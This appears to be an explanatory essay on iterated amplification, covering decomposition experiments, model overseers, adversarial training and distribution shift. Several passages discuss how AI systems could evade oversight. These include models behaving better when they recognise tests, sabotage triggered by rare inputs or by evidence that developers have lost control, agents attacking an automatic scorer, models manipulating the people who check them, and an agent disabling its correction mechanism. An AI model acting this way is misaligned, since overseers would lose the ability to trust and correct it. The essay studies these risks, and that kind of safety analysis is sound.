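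The researchers supplied the strategy so they could test whether models could carry out a long plan without also testing whether they could invent one. In earlier tests they cite, where the task was not split, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves. Beyond that, their success rate fell to zero.

In the cost model that Meyerson and colleagues built, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because voting on a piece requires several calls that agree on all of it. A language model that gets each move right with probability 0.99 gets 100 moves in a row right 37 per cent of the time, but 1,000 moves in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts.

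This is strong evidence that small pieces make chance failures easier to correct, but it gives little reason to expect the same on tasks without a known rule. The position of the disks is all the information the next call requires, whereas a translator usually needs context beyond the sentence being translated. The researchers also tried a more general version in which models propose ways to split a task in two and vote on the proposals. They call its early results on multiplying large numbers promising, but leave open how to find good splits in general.

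They also expect safety benefits. A call that sees only a small step should be easier to audit, and collusion between separate calls should be harder. Christiano has similar expectations, but the experiment measured neither benefit and gave no call a misleading input.

### Letting the model choose the pieces

Models can increasingly split tasks themselves. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break up questions such as which role in *Finding Nemo* was played by the actress who had played Martha Alston. The system searched the web for each part and answered about 30 per cent of such questions correctly. On estimates, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, its steps matched people's only 15 per cent of the time.

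In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab went much further with GPT-5. Their system stores a long text outside the model and gives the model only the text's length, its opening and a way to access the rest. The model writes code to split the text into parts, and can call a smaller model on any number of them. If the designers allow several levels of calls, the called models can make calls of their own.

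This is much like meta-execution, in which a copy starts with a pointer and chooses what to open. But nothing keeps the pieces small, and the purpose is to handle long texts well. The scores below, out of 100, come from four kinds of task:

| Method | Questions about computer code | Research in 1,000 documents | Totals over a long list | Comparing all pairs in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the input directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
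| Stored text, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Stored text, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Stored text, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The top row fairly tests reading the whole input only on the two list tasks, because many of the other inputs were too long for GPT-5. On the code and document tasks, nearly all of the improvement came from storing the text and searching it with code. Another system that kept the text in a file scored 94 on the document task, higher than any version of the recursive system. With Qwen3-Coder instead of GPT-5, adding a level of calls lowered the score on the code task from 66 to 56.

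Splitting helped most on questions whose answers depend on nearly everything in the input. Comparing all pairs in a list is an extreme case, since a list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. On these questions, each added level of splitting raised the score. But there were only 20 of them, and a list of separate entries is easy to split. The results don't show whether splitting preserves the tone of a letter or the theme of a novel.

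Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 recordings of a much larger model using the system, which improved the small model's scores on the four tasks by a median of 28 per cent. The small model learned to write the code and make the calls, much as the second model in the 2018 experiments learned to predict H's subqueries. Unlike a distilled agent, which would answer at once, it still has to make those calls for every new text.

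*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a stricter form of separation. A model working on a subproblem sees only the text for that subproblem, and only its answer goes back to the calculation that called it. This is closer to what Christiano had in mind, because the caller never sees the reasoning behind an answer, though a harmful answer could still get through.

### The missing security test

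These experiments cover several parts of the proposal, but never all on the same task. The loop worked when a program was the overseer, people split ordinary questions slowly and with mixed success, and models followed a known rule through a million steps. None trained a fast model on answers from a tree of people and then used the model to help the same people with harder questions. They also did not test whether a group of well-meaning members keeps its user informed and in control.

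The experiments in ordinary language used much larger pieces than Christiano's argument for security allows. Ought's judges read up to about 100 words and OpenAI's model up to about 1,500. Each call in the Towers of Hanoi experiment had to handle only a few facts, but its prompt also contained the full strategy. The results therefore can't settle Dai's disagreement with Christiano about how much a group could understand if nobody in it reads more than ten words.

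The central claim, that splitting makes a group harder to corrupt, has even less support. Researchers could test it directly by hiding harmful instructions in long documents and comparing a model that reads each document whole with groups that work with smaller and smaller pieces. If Christiano is right, fewer attacks should succeed as the pieces shrink, even when the attacker knows how the group works. Researchers would also have to measure how many ordinary questions each group can still answer, because a group could resist the attacks simply by failing to understand the documents.

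Such a test would show how well splitting protects models, but people might react differently to the same pieces. The 2018 experiments avoided this problem because their overseer was a program with a few fixed rules, which no argument could corrupt.

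## Removing the human

A program with fixed rules could also replace a low-bandwidth human overseer, because the overseer may see only a finite set of inputs. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders points out that someone could show a person every input in the set, record the replies, and use the resulting table instead of the person.

Each row of the table pairs what a copy has seen so far with what the person did next. The question about the Great Depression would need rows like these:

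| What the copy has seen | Recorded action |
|---|---|
| "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" | Ask "When did [a] happen?" |
| The same question and a pointer [d] to a date | Ask "Is [d] later than 1929?" |
| All of that and the reply "yes" | Answer "no" |
| All of that and the reply "no" | Ask "What did [a] lead to?" |

Software finds the row, carries out the action, adds the reply to what the copy has seen, and finds the next row. If a person's replies vary, the table can hold several replies to each input. A table with 100 million rows of 100 bytes each would take 10 gigabytes and fit on a phone.

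Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that an amplified table could do some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth human could do it, since the two give the same replies. A low-bandwidth copy can notice only what its few words reveal, and its reaction to those words is already in the table. A tree of such copies is therefore unlike a huge organisation whose members would notice if something odd were going on. Saunders sees advantages in an AI that learns from people how to reason, such as common sense about human motives and fewer strange surprises, but he counts them only in favour of high-bandwidth oversight.

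The table can still be powerful, because a table of 64 rules is enough to run any program. Its power depends on whether 100 million human replies make a good table. Amplification also keeps the table small. A table that answered every possible 20-word message directly, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁸⁰ rows. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how short a program containing a complete table can be, and even the most compact encoding has to represent every input separately.

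Filling in the table would take the same 500 person-years as testing every input. If people make a mistake once in 1,000 questions, about 100,000 rows will be wrong, and the table will repeat each mistake at every lookup, whereas a person might get the question right the next time. Voting among copies can't correct these mistakes because every copy reads the same row, so the vote has to happen while people are filling in the table. If three people answered each question and their mistakes were independent, about 300 rows would still be wrong, and the work would take 1,500 person-years.

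Unlike the copies in a tree, the people who fill in the table also can't start fresh on each question. If one question corrupts someone, all their later replies are suspect.

### Human transistors

In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai objected that training overseers to spot ambiguities in small pieces of text seemed as hard as writing an algorithm that models people and reliably finds the errors in its own model. He asked why a computer shouldn't be given the instructions instead if such overseers would only be "human transistors" that carry them out.

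Christiano gave two answers. He thought the more important one was that people may be able to write an algorithm that gives the right answers but is exponentially slow, and that amplification could make it fast enough to compete with other AI systems.

Chess has an algorithm of this kind. A player is winning if some move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a short program can apply this rule to every possible continuation. It would play perfectly, but with 30 possible moves in each position and 80 moves in a game, it would have to examine about 10¹¹⁸ lines of play. A trained network can estimate who is winning without looking that far ahead. In Christiano's proposal, the written algorithm would likewise define the right answers, and the distilled agent would learn to predict them.

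Dai pointed out that this leaves nothing for a human to do. An algorithm could be the first overseer, and iterated amplification would be only one way of approximating that algorithm. Christiano agreed that another method would do just as well if it could compete with deep reinforcement learning, but he didn't know of one. Dai thought there might be a shortcut tailored to the algorithm, as there is for many other problems. Christiano replied that the approximation has to use the power of the learning method it competes with, and he doubted that one could find a way to do that from the form of the algorithm.

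A slow algorithm is also not enough, because distillation has to learn its intermediate steps. In the same discussion, someone gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics might split this into the steps of a simulation, which could be much harder for a model to learn than the property itself. The full tree would still give the right answer, but a tree with distilled branches would get stuck. The reply was that iterated amplification should use whatever lets an ordinary trained model make the prediction, but if that is a rule nobody understands, someone has to show it is safe. Christiano's first answer therefore needs an algorithm that is correct, safe and made of learnable steps, and nobody has written one for general reasoning.

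Christiano's other answer was that even people restricted to small inputs can express far more than hand-written code. Dai asked for an instruction that such a person could follow but that nobody could easily turn into a program. Saunders suggested a copy that sees one word of a sentence and has pointers to the rest. It lists the word's possible meanings and, for each one, sends out a subquery asking what the sentence would then mean. A program with a dictionary could do the same, but Saunders argued that in a world without dictionaries, preparing a person for this task would take much less effort than compiling a dictionary. Dai found this unsatisfying, because dictionaries do exist and wouldn't be very expensive to produce if they didn't.

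Dai's objection seems right for single words. Christiano replied that the same approach works for grammatical phrases of up to ten words, which is a stronger example. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million two-word combinations. An English speaker knows what "cold coffee", "cold call" and "cold war" mean, but a program that combined dictionary entries would get the last two wrong.

Christiano gave other examples of small questions that a person can help answer. A copy might be asked for a fact that relates humans, age and the ocean, and reply that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. It might be asked what "something you design for the present" could mean, and describe a thing that the listener regularly designs for use at the time. Other copies could then check whether that reading fits, or whether "the present" means a gift.

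Each of these replies could still be a row in Saunders's table. Christiano's second answer is therefore a reason to have people write the rows, but not to keep those people involved afterwards. People may no longer even have to write the rows. According to *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), a language model that knows the format of a dictionary can write entries for words it hasn't met, and people can correct those entries faster than they could write their own. At a thousand replies per second, a model could fill in 100 million rows in about 28 hours.

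### What an explicit core would contain

The table's rows have to combine to produce good reasoning, no matter who fills them in. Christiano hoped that a small core of simple questions would be enough for this. He argued that if people can reason their way to any level of sophistication, some core must exist, because all the questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would make one. He thought finding a small core would require a better understanding of intelligence.

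A messy core would consist of whatever particular people happen to reply, without anyone knowing why it works, whereas researchers would understand an explicit core. Nobody has written an explicit one, but it would presumably include rules for what to do when two lines of reasoning disagree, a question is too vague to answer, or a method has failed before.

Christiano expected a core to look something like a solution to metaphilosophy, meaning a method for doing what people do when they work on philosophical questions. They propose a principle, find a case where it gives an absurd result, and revise either the principle or their view of the case. He didn't expect a core to include answers to the questions themselves, such as which decision theory is right. A decision theory is an account of how to choose rationally, and philosophers disagree about what it should recommend in cases such as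 dealing with someone who has already predicted your choice.

Christiano's reason was that a successful system has to be able to put off such questions. If researchers built the wrong decision theory into the core, the system might use that theory to judge every argument against it. A system with a method for doing philosophy could leave the matter open and act cautiously in the meantime. This put him at odds with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that studied decision theory directly. He thought MIRI's kind of work was most likely to be valuable if it led to an explicit core, which iterated amplification could then turn into a competitive AI.

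Saunders describes the goal as an algorithm too large to run, whose output would include criteria for a good decision theory, a range of candidate theories, and an initial probability for each. Designing this algorithm might be easier than finding the right theory, just as a programmer can write a program to factor huge numbers without knowing their factors. A high-bandwidth overseer could do without the algorithm for longer, because a competent person with a good summary of the facts can often decide well without a decision theory.

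Even if the core is an explicit table and researchers understand every row, they might not be able to follow the reasoning that a billion lookups produce. A commenter on Saunders's essay came to expect tasks so small that the system would need "insane amounts of structure" to combine them, including theories of expected value that people might find almost incomprehensible.

Christiano guessed that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it uses an explicit core that people understand and a 50 per cent chance that it uses a messy one learned from humans. He gave no calculation, and the estimate doesn't cover how likely amplification is to work. He thought an explicit core would make amplification much easier to analyse, and might make it much easier to verify how the trained agent behaves.

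### Models as overseers

Recent work has mostly trained models to do the overseer's job instead. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people will find it hard to keep splitting tasks as these become more complex. It points to evidence that reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer, can learn to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI could solve. In Constitutional AI, an earlier form of AI feedback, a model judges answers against a written list of principles.

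People don't always add much as judges either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes AI assistance for human judges as having a mixed record. In one of its examples, people using CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in other models' work, did better than people alone but no better than CriticGPT alone.

Mathematics has gone furthest in removing people. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model called the generator writes proofs and another called the verifier looks for errors in them. At first, human experts labelled the verifier's training proofs, using several of the verifier's own analyses to help them find problems. The researchers noticed that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, so they had models do the checking too. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and any problem it reports counts as real only if most of several further checks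 confirm it. If no problem is confirmed, the proof is labelled correct. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

This is a small amplification loop without a person in it, since many calls to the verifier produce the labels that train its successor. If the verifier can't recognise some kind of flaw at all, every analysis misses it, and the successor is trained on a proof that the vote has wrongly labelled correct.

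*LeanPRM* (2026) avoids this circularity by getting its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean can introduce new errors, so the researchers kept only proofs in which the first failure was a mathematical mistake. This gave them 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs without any human labelling. With the same training method and budget, verifiers trained on these labels did better than verifiers trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. This is strong evidence that people aren't always the best source of labels, but only for subjects in which a program can check the answers, which excludes questions such as how much disruption a city should accept for a cheaper transit line.

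### Where the human judgement goes

In most of these systems, people still contribute, but at a different stage. *ProofVerifier* (2026) uses labels that several models all agree on, and people check samples from each group of similar proofs. In the groups that passed, the labels matched human judgement 94.3 per cent of the time on average. The checking took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with at least 1,200 to label the training set of about 20,000 proofs by hand. If the average held for the whole set, people would disagree with about 1,100 of the labels.

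For tasks less exact than proofs, much of the human judgement goes into instructions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a model-based judge of AI agents that operate computers. One human expert designed its roughly 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which include scoring instructions and rules for classifying errors. The judge therefore applies that expert's idea of success to every case.

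*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) keeps a person but gives them much less to do. An algorithm questions a model and needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim. The model's answers can influence later questions, so the guarantee has to hold for every course the conversation might take. Otherwise the model could steer the conversation towards questions that the person judges badly.

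People also still define the overseer's goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for oversight as good as that of a human who understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. This is close to the "enlightened judgment" that Christiano wanted HCH to capture. A model can try to predict what such a person would decide, but nobody can check the prediction because no such person exists.

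Replacing the human with a model does solve some of the problems with H. A model can judge its millionth case as carefully as its first. An adversary can't coerce it by threatening its family or wear it down over several weeks. Researchers can also rerun it on the same input, change the wording, and compare the results, which they can't do with a person who remembers the earlier attempt.

A model can still manipulate the people who check its work. The study of computer-use agents measured agreement in two ways. In one, people judged a case without seeing the model's verdict. In the other, they read its reasoning and said whether they endorsed the verdict, so a persuasive but wrong model could score well. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites a finding that raters avoid relying too much on a model if they see its evidence but not its verdict. It also cites evidence that people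 who see a model's answers rely on them too much when the model is least confident, which is when human input is most needed.

The model can also be a target. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face targeted the automatic scorer, and didn't have to persuade anyone.

A model overseer also has a training distribution, and the systems it judges can produce work outside that distribution. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the generator's proofs become harder for the verifier to judge as the generator improves. H faces the same difficulty, but the researchers could retrain the verifier between rounds. Retraining helps only if the new labels are right. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), which reviews methods for judging reasoning step by step, warns that automatic labelling can spread errors, inherit the verifier's limits and depart from how people prefer to reason.

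A model overseer lacks an important advantage of Saunders's table, which is that testers could check every row. They can't check every proof a verifier might have to read. A designer could restrict a model to the same 100 million inputs and have people or programs examine all its replies, but the system would then lose everything a low-bandwidth overseer fails to understand. The proof verifiers read whole proofs, so their reliability on new cases depends on what they have learned from, which developers can change much more easily for a model than for a person.

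## Widening the training distribution

In iterated amplification, developers could widen the training of both the overseer and the distilled agent, and the two changes protect against different failures. If the overseer practises on strange and misleading questions before the work starts, the agent has better answers to copy, but it may still go wrong on inputs absent from its training. Training the agent on a wider range of inputs makes it copy the overseer more faithfully, including the overseer's mistakes.

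### Preparing the overseer

Saunders wanted the overseer to have training, a manual and rehearsals. He called this precomputation, because people do the thinking before the system needs it. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he argued that even if an ambiguity is too subtle for someone to notice in 15 minutes, a community of AI researchers with plenty of time might be able to train that person to find it with the help of assistants.

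A manual could help a copy that is asked "how can one prevent [y]?" and can't see that [y] means the user switching the system off. The manual could include a rule that, before answering any question about preventing something, copies check whether that thing is a person's decision to make.

Saunders's example is the universal prior, a rule for making predictions that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favours the shortest. Christiano has argued that some of those programs could contain intelligent beings who would shape the predictions for their own ends. An untrained assistant may think the rule is a good one, and few people would think of this danger in the middle of a task, but anyone who has read the argument beforehand knows to avoid the rule.

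Dai asked how it helps to train people to avoid certain actions if they still can't find the ambiguities in a request. Saunders replied that he had the narrower aim of keeping overseers from starting harmful searches. They could use their own judgement about how to do a task well, as long as they stayed within the safe options. He added that instructions in ordinary language are harder to verify than a formal algorithm.

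He expected the preparation itself to be safe because people would do it in normal circumstances. That seems right for reading a manual, but it is less clear for rehearsals, because a realistic imitation of a manipulative argument is itself a manipulative argument. An attack strong enough to teach the trainee much might also corrupt the trainee without the trainers noticing.

The effectiveness of preparation also depends on the overseer's bandwidth. A low-bandwidth overseer has few enough possible inputs for people to search them all for attacks, so preparation could in principle cover everything the overseer will ever see. A high-bandwidth overseer can practise only on examples and has to generalise from them, as a machine learning system does.

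### Keeping the human in familiar conditions

Wei Dai has suggested almost the opposite. If people behave well only in a small range of situations, designers could keep them inside that range.

He imagines an idealised human, for example a detailed computer simulation of someone's brain. The simulated person lives in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other simulated people for company. Nothing changes too fast for them, and no powerful agent outside it can manipulate them. The AI's final goal refers to what a group of these people would conclude after careful reflection.

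Such a simulation would take far too much computation, so Dai proposes a hybrid in which the AI receives the final goal and a hint that, for now, it can serve this goal by learning from real people. If those people later become corrupted, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop depending on them and work out what the idealised group would want.

Ordinary imitation teaches the AI to match a corrupted person's answers, whereas the hybrid treats them only as evidence about a different standard, so the AI can in principle recognise them as bad evidence. However, people may lose the ability to correct the AI. Christiano has said that an AI which effectively pursued a definition of his long-term values would probably disempower him in the short term. He would call it aligned but not corrigible. An AI that wrongly concluded that its users had become corrupted would also stop listening to them.

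One commenter said he would often trust real people in a new situation more than idealised people who reason about it from afar. Christiano answered that the idealised people can choose any experience they think would improve their judgement, without the limits that technology and competition place on real people. Their experience would also widen, but at a pace they choose. He accepted that the set-up could distort their judgement in other ways. They might conclude that they live in a simulation and act differently, or they might favour their simulated selves over the real people they stand for.

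### Training that continues during use

Christiano usually imagines that the agent never stops training. Some of the users' questions go to the slow amplified system, and the agent learns from the answers. If users start asking about something new, those questions soon appear in the training data, so the training distribution continues to match the test distribution.

*Low stakes alignment* develops this argument for cases where no single decision matters much. After the inputs change, the agent may do badly for a while, but it adapts as retraining continues. Since each bad decision does little harm, the whole adaptation period does little harm too.

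Christiano compares this to a regret bound, a mathematical limit on how much a system loses by learning as it goes. Let θₜ be the model's settings at decision t, and let ℓₜ be the loss from that decision. The regret after T decisions is

R(T) = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σ ℓₜ(θ).

The second sum is the total loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. If the losses are convex, which means roughly that learning can't get stuck in a poor solution, gradient descent can keep R(T) below c√T for some constant c, even when the questions change. With c = 1, the agent's total loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 100 more than the best fixed model's, or 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions, the excess is at most 0.001 per decision.

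Neural network losses aren't convex, and as Christiano says, researchers usually can't prove much about them. He thinks the evidence so far is consistent with such a bound holding for them in practice.

Retraining works well for a shop whose agent handles refunds. If a new product confuses the agent and it wrongly pays out £20 a thousand times before it adapts, the shop loses £20,000. But if the agent also runs the shop's computers, one error could delete every customer record and the backups. Retraining could teach the agent not to repeat the mistake, but it wouldn't restore the records. Christiano is concerned about a model that fails on new inputs by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it, after which no more retraining takes place.

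Small decisions can also add up. As a critic of Christiano's approach pointed out, an agent with a wrong picture of the world will err in the same direction on many of them, and voting can't correct errors like that.

Iterated amplification also changes the inputs by itself. As H's helpers get better, H attempts harder questions and asks new kinds of subquery. If one in 100 subqueries is of a new kind and the agent gets half of those wrong, an answer that uses 16 subqueries will contain at least one such error about 8 per cent of the time. Retraining will eventually teach the agent the new kind, but H may already have used the wrong answers, and some may have entered the training data for the next agent. In the 2018 experiments, the programmers avoided this by making sure in advance that the training questions covered every subquestion.

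### Good on average and never malicious

Christiano's response is to ask for two guarantees:

- **Performance:** the agent does well on average over the training distribution.
- **Control:** the agent never deliberately causes harm, whatever input it receives.

Continued training is suited to performance, which depends only on what inputs occur and how often. An average result can't establish control, because control has to hold even for inputs nobody has seen.

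An agent might make an ordinary mistake on one question in 1,000 and commit sabotage on one in a billion. If the sabotage does as much damage as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, it raises the average loss by only 0.1%, so training creates almost no pressure to remove it. Yet if the agent answered a billion questions a day, it would commit sabotage about once a day. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes the related point that if developers simply add acceptable behaviour to the things they reward, the agent will behave acceptably only on average, and only while the inputs resemble those used in training.

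The control guarantee has to hold on every input, but it requires much less of the agent on each one. The agent may answer a bizarre question with nonsense or do nothing, as long as it doesn't use its intelligence against people. Christiano said he strongly believes that alignment shouldn't depend on detailed claims about how an AI will generalise to new inputs, though he thinks it is reasonable to hope that the AI won't actively do harm on them. He therefore didn't think that control required getting an AI to generalise as a person would, or that this was even an especially promising way to achieve it.

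zhukeepa disagreed, at least for general and open-ended tasks. He accepted that an AI can safely play Go or prove theorems without generalising like a person, and that developers might split some larger tasks into narrow ones of this kind. For the rest, he expected an AI with good intentions to cause a catastrophe by mistake. Neither guarantee rules this out, because performance covers only familiar inputs and control covers only deliberate harm.

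Christiano thought such mistakes were rare and expected them to be mostly things like accidentally starting a nuclear war. He didn't think human-like generalisation would protect especially well against those.

### Searching for the inputs that cause harm

The most direct way to pursue control is adversarial training:

1. Developers train the agent on ordinary inputs.
2. A searcher, either a person or another model, looks for inputs on which the agent does something unacceptable.
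3. The overseer examines each suspicious input and the agent's response, and decides whether the response really is unacceptable.
4. Developers add the failures to the training data with acceptable responses, and train the agent again.
5. The searcher starts over with the new agent, and the cycle continues until the search finds nothing.

Amplification could help with the third step. An overseer assisted by copies of the current agent may understand more than the agent being tested, and may recognise a harmful plan that would fool an unaided person. Christiano thought adversarial training was much more likely to work with such an overseer. He thought other researchers were pessimistic partly because they pictured an overseer much less intelligent than the AI.

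With image classifiers, a program searches at each training step for the small change to a picture that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered picture. This works better than many other defences, which only make errors harder for a simple search to find. But a stronger search, such as one that tries every possible change, could still find errors.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tried the method on language. One model proposed continuations of a piece of text, and a second had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. People looked for injuries that the second model missed, some of them with a tool that helped them search, and the researchers trained the model on what they found. The second model could then block anything even slightly doubtful without making the text much worse.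 Adversarial training increased the time it took to find another failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

This was real progress, but the searchers still succeeded in under an hour, on a task where anyone can recognise a failure. Even a longer search might not find every failure. Christiano gives the example of an agent whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. One year of searching would find 24 failures, and a search a million times as long would find only 20 more. The world is much more complex than any training procedure, so it could still produce inputs that nobody had found.

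Some inputs are practically impossible for a searcher to construct. Suppose an agent behaves well unless it reads the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. The agent can check the factors with one multiplication, but no searcher could find them with today's methods and computers. A more realistic agent might change its behaviour only when it reads convincing evidence that its developers have lost control of it. A searcher could forge a few news reports, but not the thousands of consistent details that the real event would produce.

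Relaxed adversarial training tries to avoid this problem by letting the searcher describe an input without constructing it, such as "a message that contains the prime factors". Someone then has to judge how the agent would respond to such a message. This probably requires looking inside the model, since nobody can run it on an input that hasn't been constructed.

Christiano argues that looking inside the model might work, because gradient descent only develops abilities that the model uses in training. A part that did nothing in training therefore can't be intelligent. To cause harm cleverly on a strange input, the model has to use reasoning that also runs on ordinary inputs, where researchers could look for it. One commenter wasn't confident that this would hold for a generally intelligent system, and doubted that researchers could ever know their tools had revealed every possible failure.

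Many rounds of training on what the tools reveal may leave only the failures that researchers can't understand. Christiano therefore thought that developers should treat the discovery of a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rethink the project, unless they have great faith in their methods.

### What broader training has achieved

Capability alone has not removed the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero were still highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, as were language models with much more general abilities. It concludes that worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance.

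Narrow training causes failures even without an adversary. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda for dealing with shifts in the training distribution, gives examples. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Broader data has helped in some cases. Face classifiers trained on a racially balanced set did better overall, and more consistently across racial groups, than classifiers of the same design trained mostly on white faces. But this worked because the developers knew which kinds of face were missing. Language models of all sizes still do worse after many kinds of shift.

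An agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game, can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so nothing distinguishes getting the coin from reaching the right-hand wall. The agent learns to collect the coin about 95 per cent of the time. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still skilfully avoids enemies and jumps over gaps, but it runs past the coin to the wall.

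Some training for good behaviour carries over to new situations. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on models trained to reason about written rules against covert behaviour. On 26 tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent before the training to 0.4 per cent after it.

These figures are harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. During one experimental training run, a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found that the more aware models were of being tested, the fewer covert actions they took.

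Suppose a model behaves badly at a rate q, except when it recognises a test, in which case it always behaves well. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, the testers measure

q(1 − r).

With q = 10 per cent, raising r from 2 to 20.6 per cent lowers the measured rate from 9.8 to 7.9 per cent, although the model behaves no better in real use. Recognition alone could explain the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent only if o3 had gone from recognising none of the tests to recognising about 97 per cent of them, so the training probably improved its behaviour as well. But researchers count recognition by reading a model's written reasoning, so they miss any that the model doesn't write down.

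Christiano described this kind of problem with a story about aliens who bred humans to be mathematicians. The humans solve every problem they receive, so the aliens find nothing wrong when they test them. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape. Testing them on more mathematical problems wouldn't reveal this, because the humans would still be captive while solving them.

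Developers who widen an agent's training distribution can add thousands of artificial situations, but they can't safely include one in which the agent really could take control. If the agent can tell that a situation is artificial, its behavior there is poor evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity. Similarly, a rehearsal is poor evidence of how a human overseer would act in a real situation if the overseer knows it is a rehearsal.

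However, a model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that an automatic program was scoring them.

### Asking for help with unfamiliar inputs

Plaut argues that no amount of training can remove distribution shift. Developers can't train an agent on every situation it might meet in the real world, and some situations only become possible after training ends because the world keeps changing. Better generalisation can't always help, because the training data may not contain the answer. If a robot has only made coffee on an empty worktop, nothing it has learned indicates whether breaking a vase there would be good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision becomes impractical with many robots, and a person may react too slowly to stop one.

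He proposes that agents learn to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, then ask a person for help and do nothing risky until they get it.

In CoinRun, Plaut's collaborators let an agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. They wanted it to collect the coin as often as possible while asking for help as rarely as possible, and compared several ways of deciding when to ask. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random, perhaps because a small yellow coin in a new place hardly changes the image. The two best methods were simple. One asked for help when the agent didn't strongly favour any action, and the other had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to ask in long levels.

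Even these were only moderately successful, and asking for help after a delay worked because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal had been dangerous, the help would often have come too late. Language models may be easier to make cautious, since Plaut and his collaborators found that prompting agents to quit in risky situations made them much safer and only slightly less helpful.

The agent also has to be honest about its uncertainty. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his method as part of training, where the designer can leave the agent unsure of its real objective, which gives it a reason to ask.

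The more often an agent asks for help, the more human time it uses. In one formal method, the agent keeps the N most plausible models of the person it is imitating, and asks that person when the models disagree too much. A larger N makes it more likely that one of the models is right, but the agent also has to ask more often. Suppose an amplification tree uses a million calls to produce one answer, and the agent asks for help once in 1,000 calls. It would send H 1,000 questions, which would take H about four working weeks to answer at ten minutes each.

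Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Wei Dai imagines a computer game in which apparently sentient creatures have evolved. Its owner might decide never to switch it off, but if the creatures turn out not to matter, this could waste resources that would have done a lot of good elsewhere.

A cautious agent also sends H the questions on which H's judgement is least reliable. This isn't a problem for the vase, because H knows about vases, but H has no more relevant experience with the creatures in the game than the agent does. H can rely only on the manual, help from other copies, and whatever ability H has to reason about things nobody has met before.

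## Whether the distilled agent stays universal

An agent that asks for help sends its strangest questions back to H and the copies, so they need to reason about things nobody has met before. Christiano hopes that with enough copies and enough time they could answer anything, and he calls a group that can do this universal. But users will mostly deal with the distilled agent, which answers at once without running the tree, so it also matters whether that agent is still universal. "Universal" can refer to three different properties.

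### Three meanings of universal

In the original sense, a group is universal if adding copies and time raises its competence without limit, while a group that isn't universal gets stuck. For example, copies that could add numbers but not compare them could total a list of any length, but they couldn't sort it however many copies were added. Christiano allows for questions that depend on facts the group doesn't have, even if an ordinary person knows them. The group then needs a good way to look for those facts and use them safely.

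In another sense, an overseer is universal if it knows everything that the system it oversees knows. Christiano defined this in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) and named it "ascription universality". He chose an awkward term partly to mark the definition as preliminary.

Finally, users need the agent to behave well on questions from any source, however little they resemble the training questions.

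A system can have one of these properties without the others. A large enough tree could find the best move in any chess position, while a small tree that oversees a strong chess program might be unable to explain why the program gave up a knight. An overseer who understood every choice an agent had made so far might still not know how it would answer new questions.

### Knowing what the agent knows

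Christiano has said that he imagines distillation combining imitation of the tree's answers with rewards, so the overseer has to supply good examples and also rate answers that the agent found by itself. Suppose an agent has worked out from a fund's accounts that the fund will soon collapse, and the overseer hasn't. If the agent recommends the fund, the overseer may rate the advice highly, and training would then reinforce it. Christiano therefore expects distillation to preserve alignment only if the overseer is smart enough compared with the agent.

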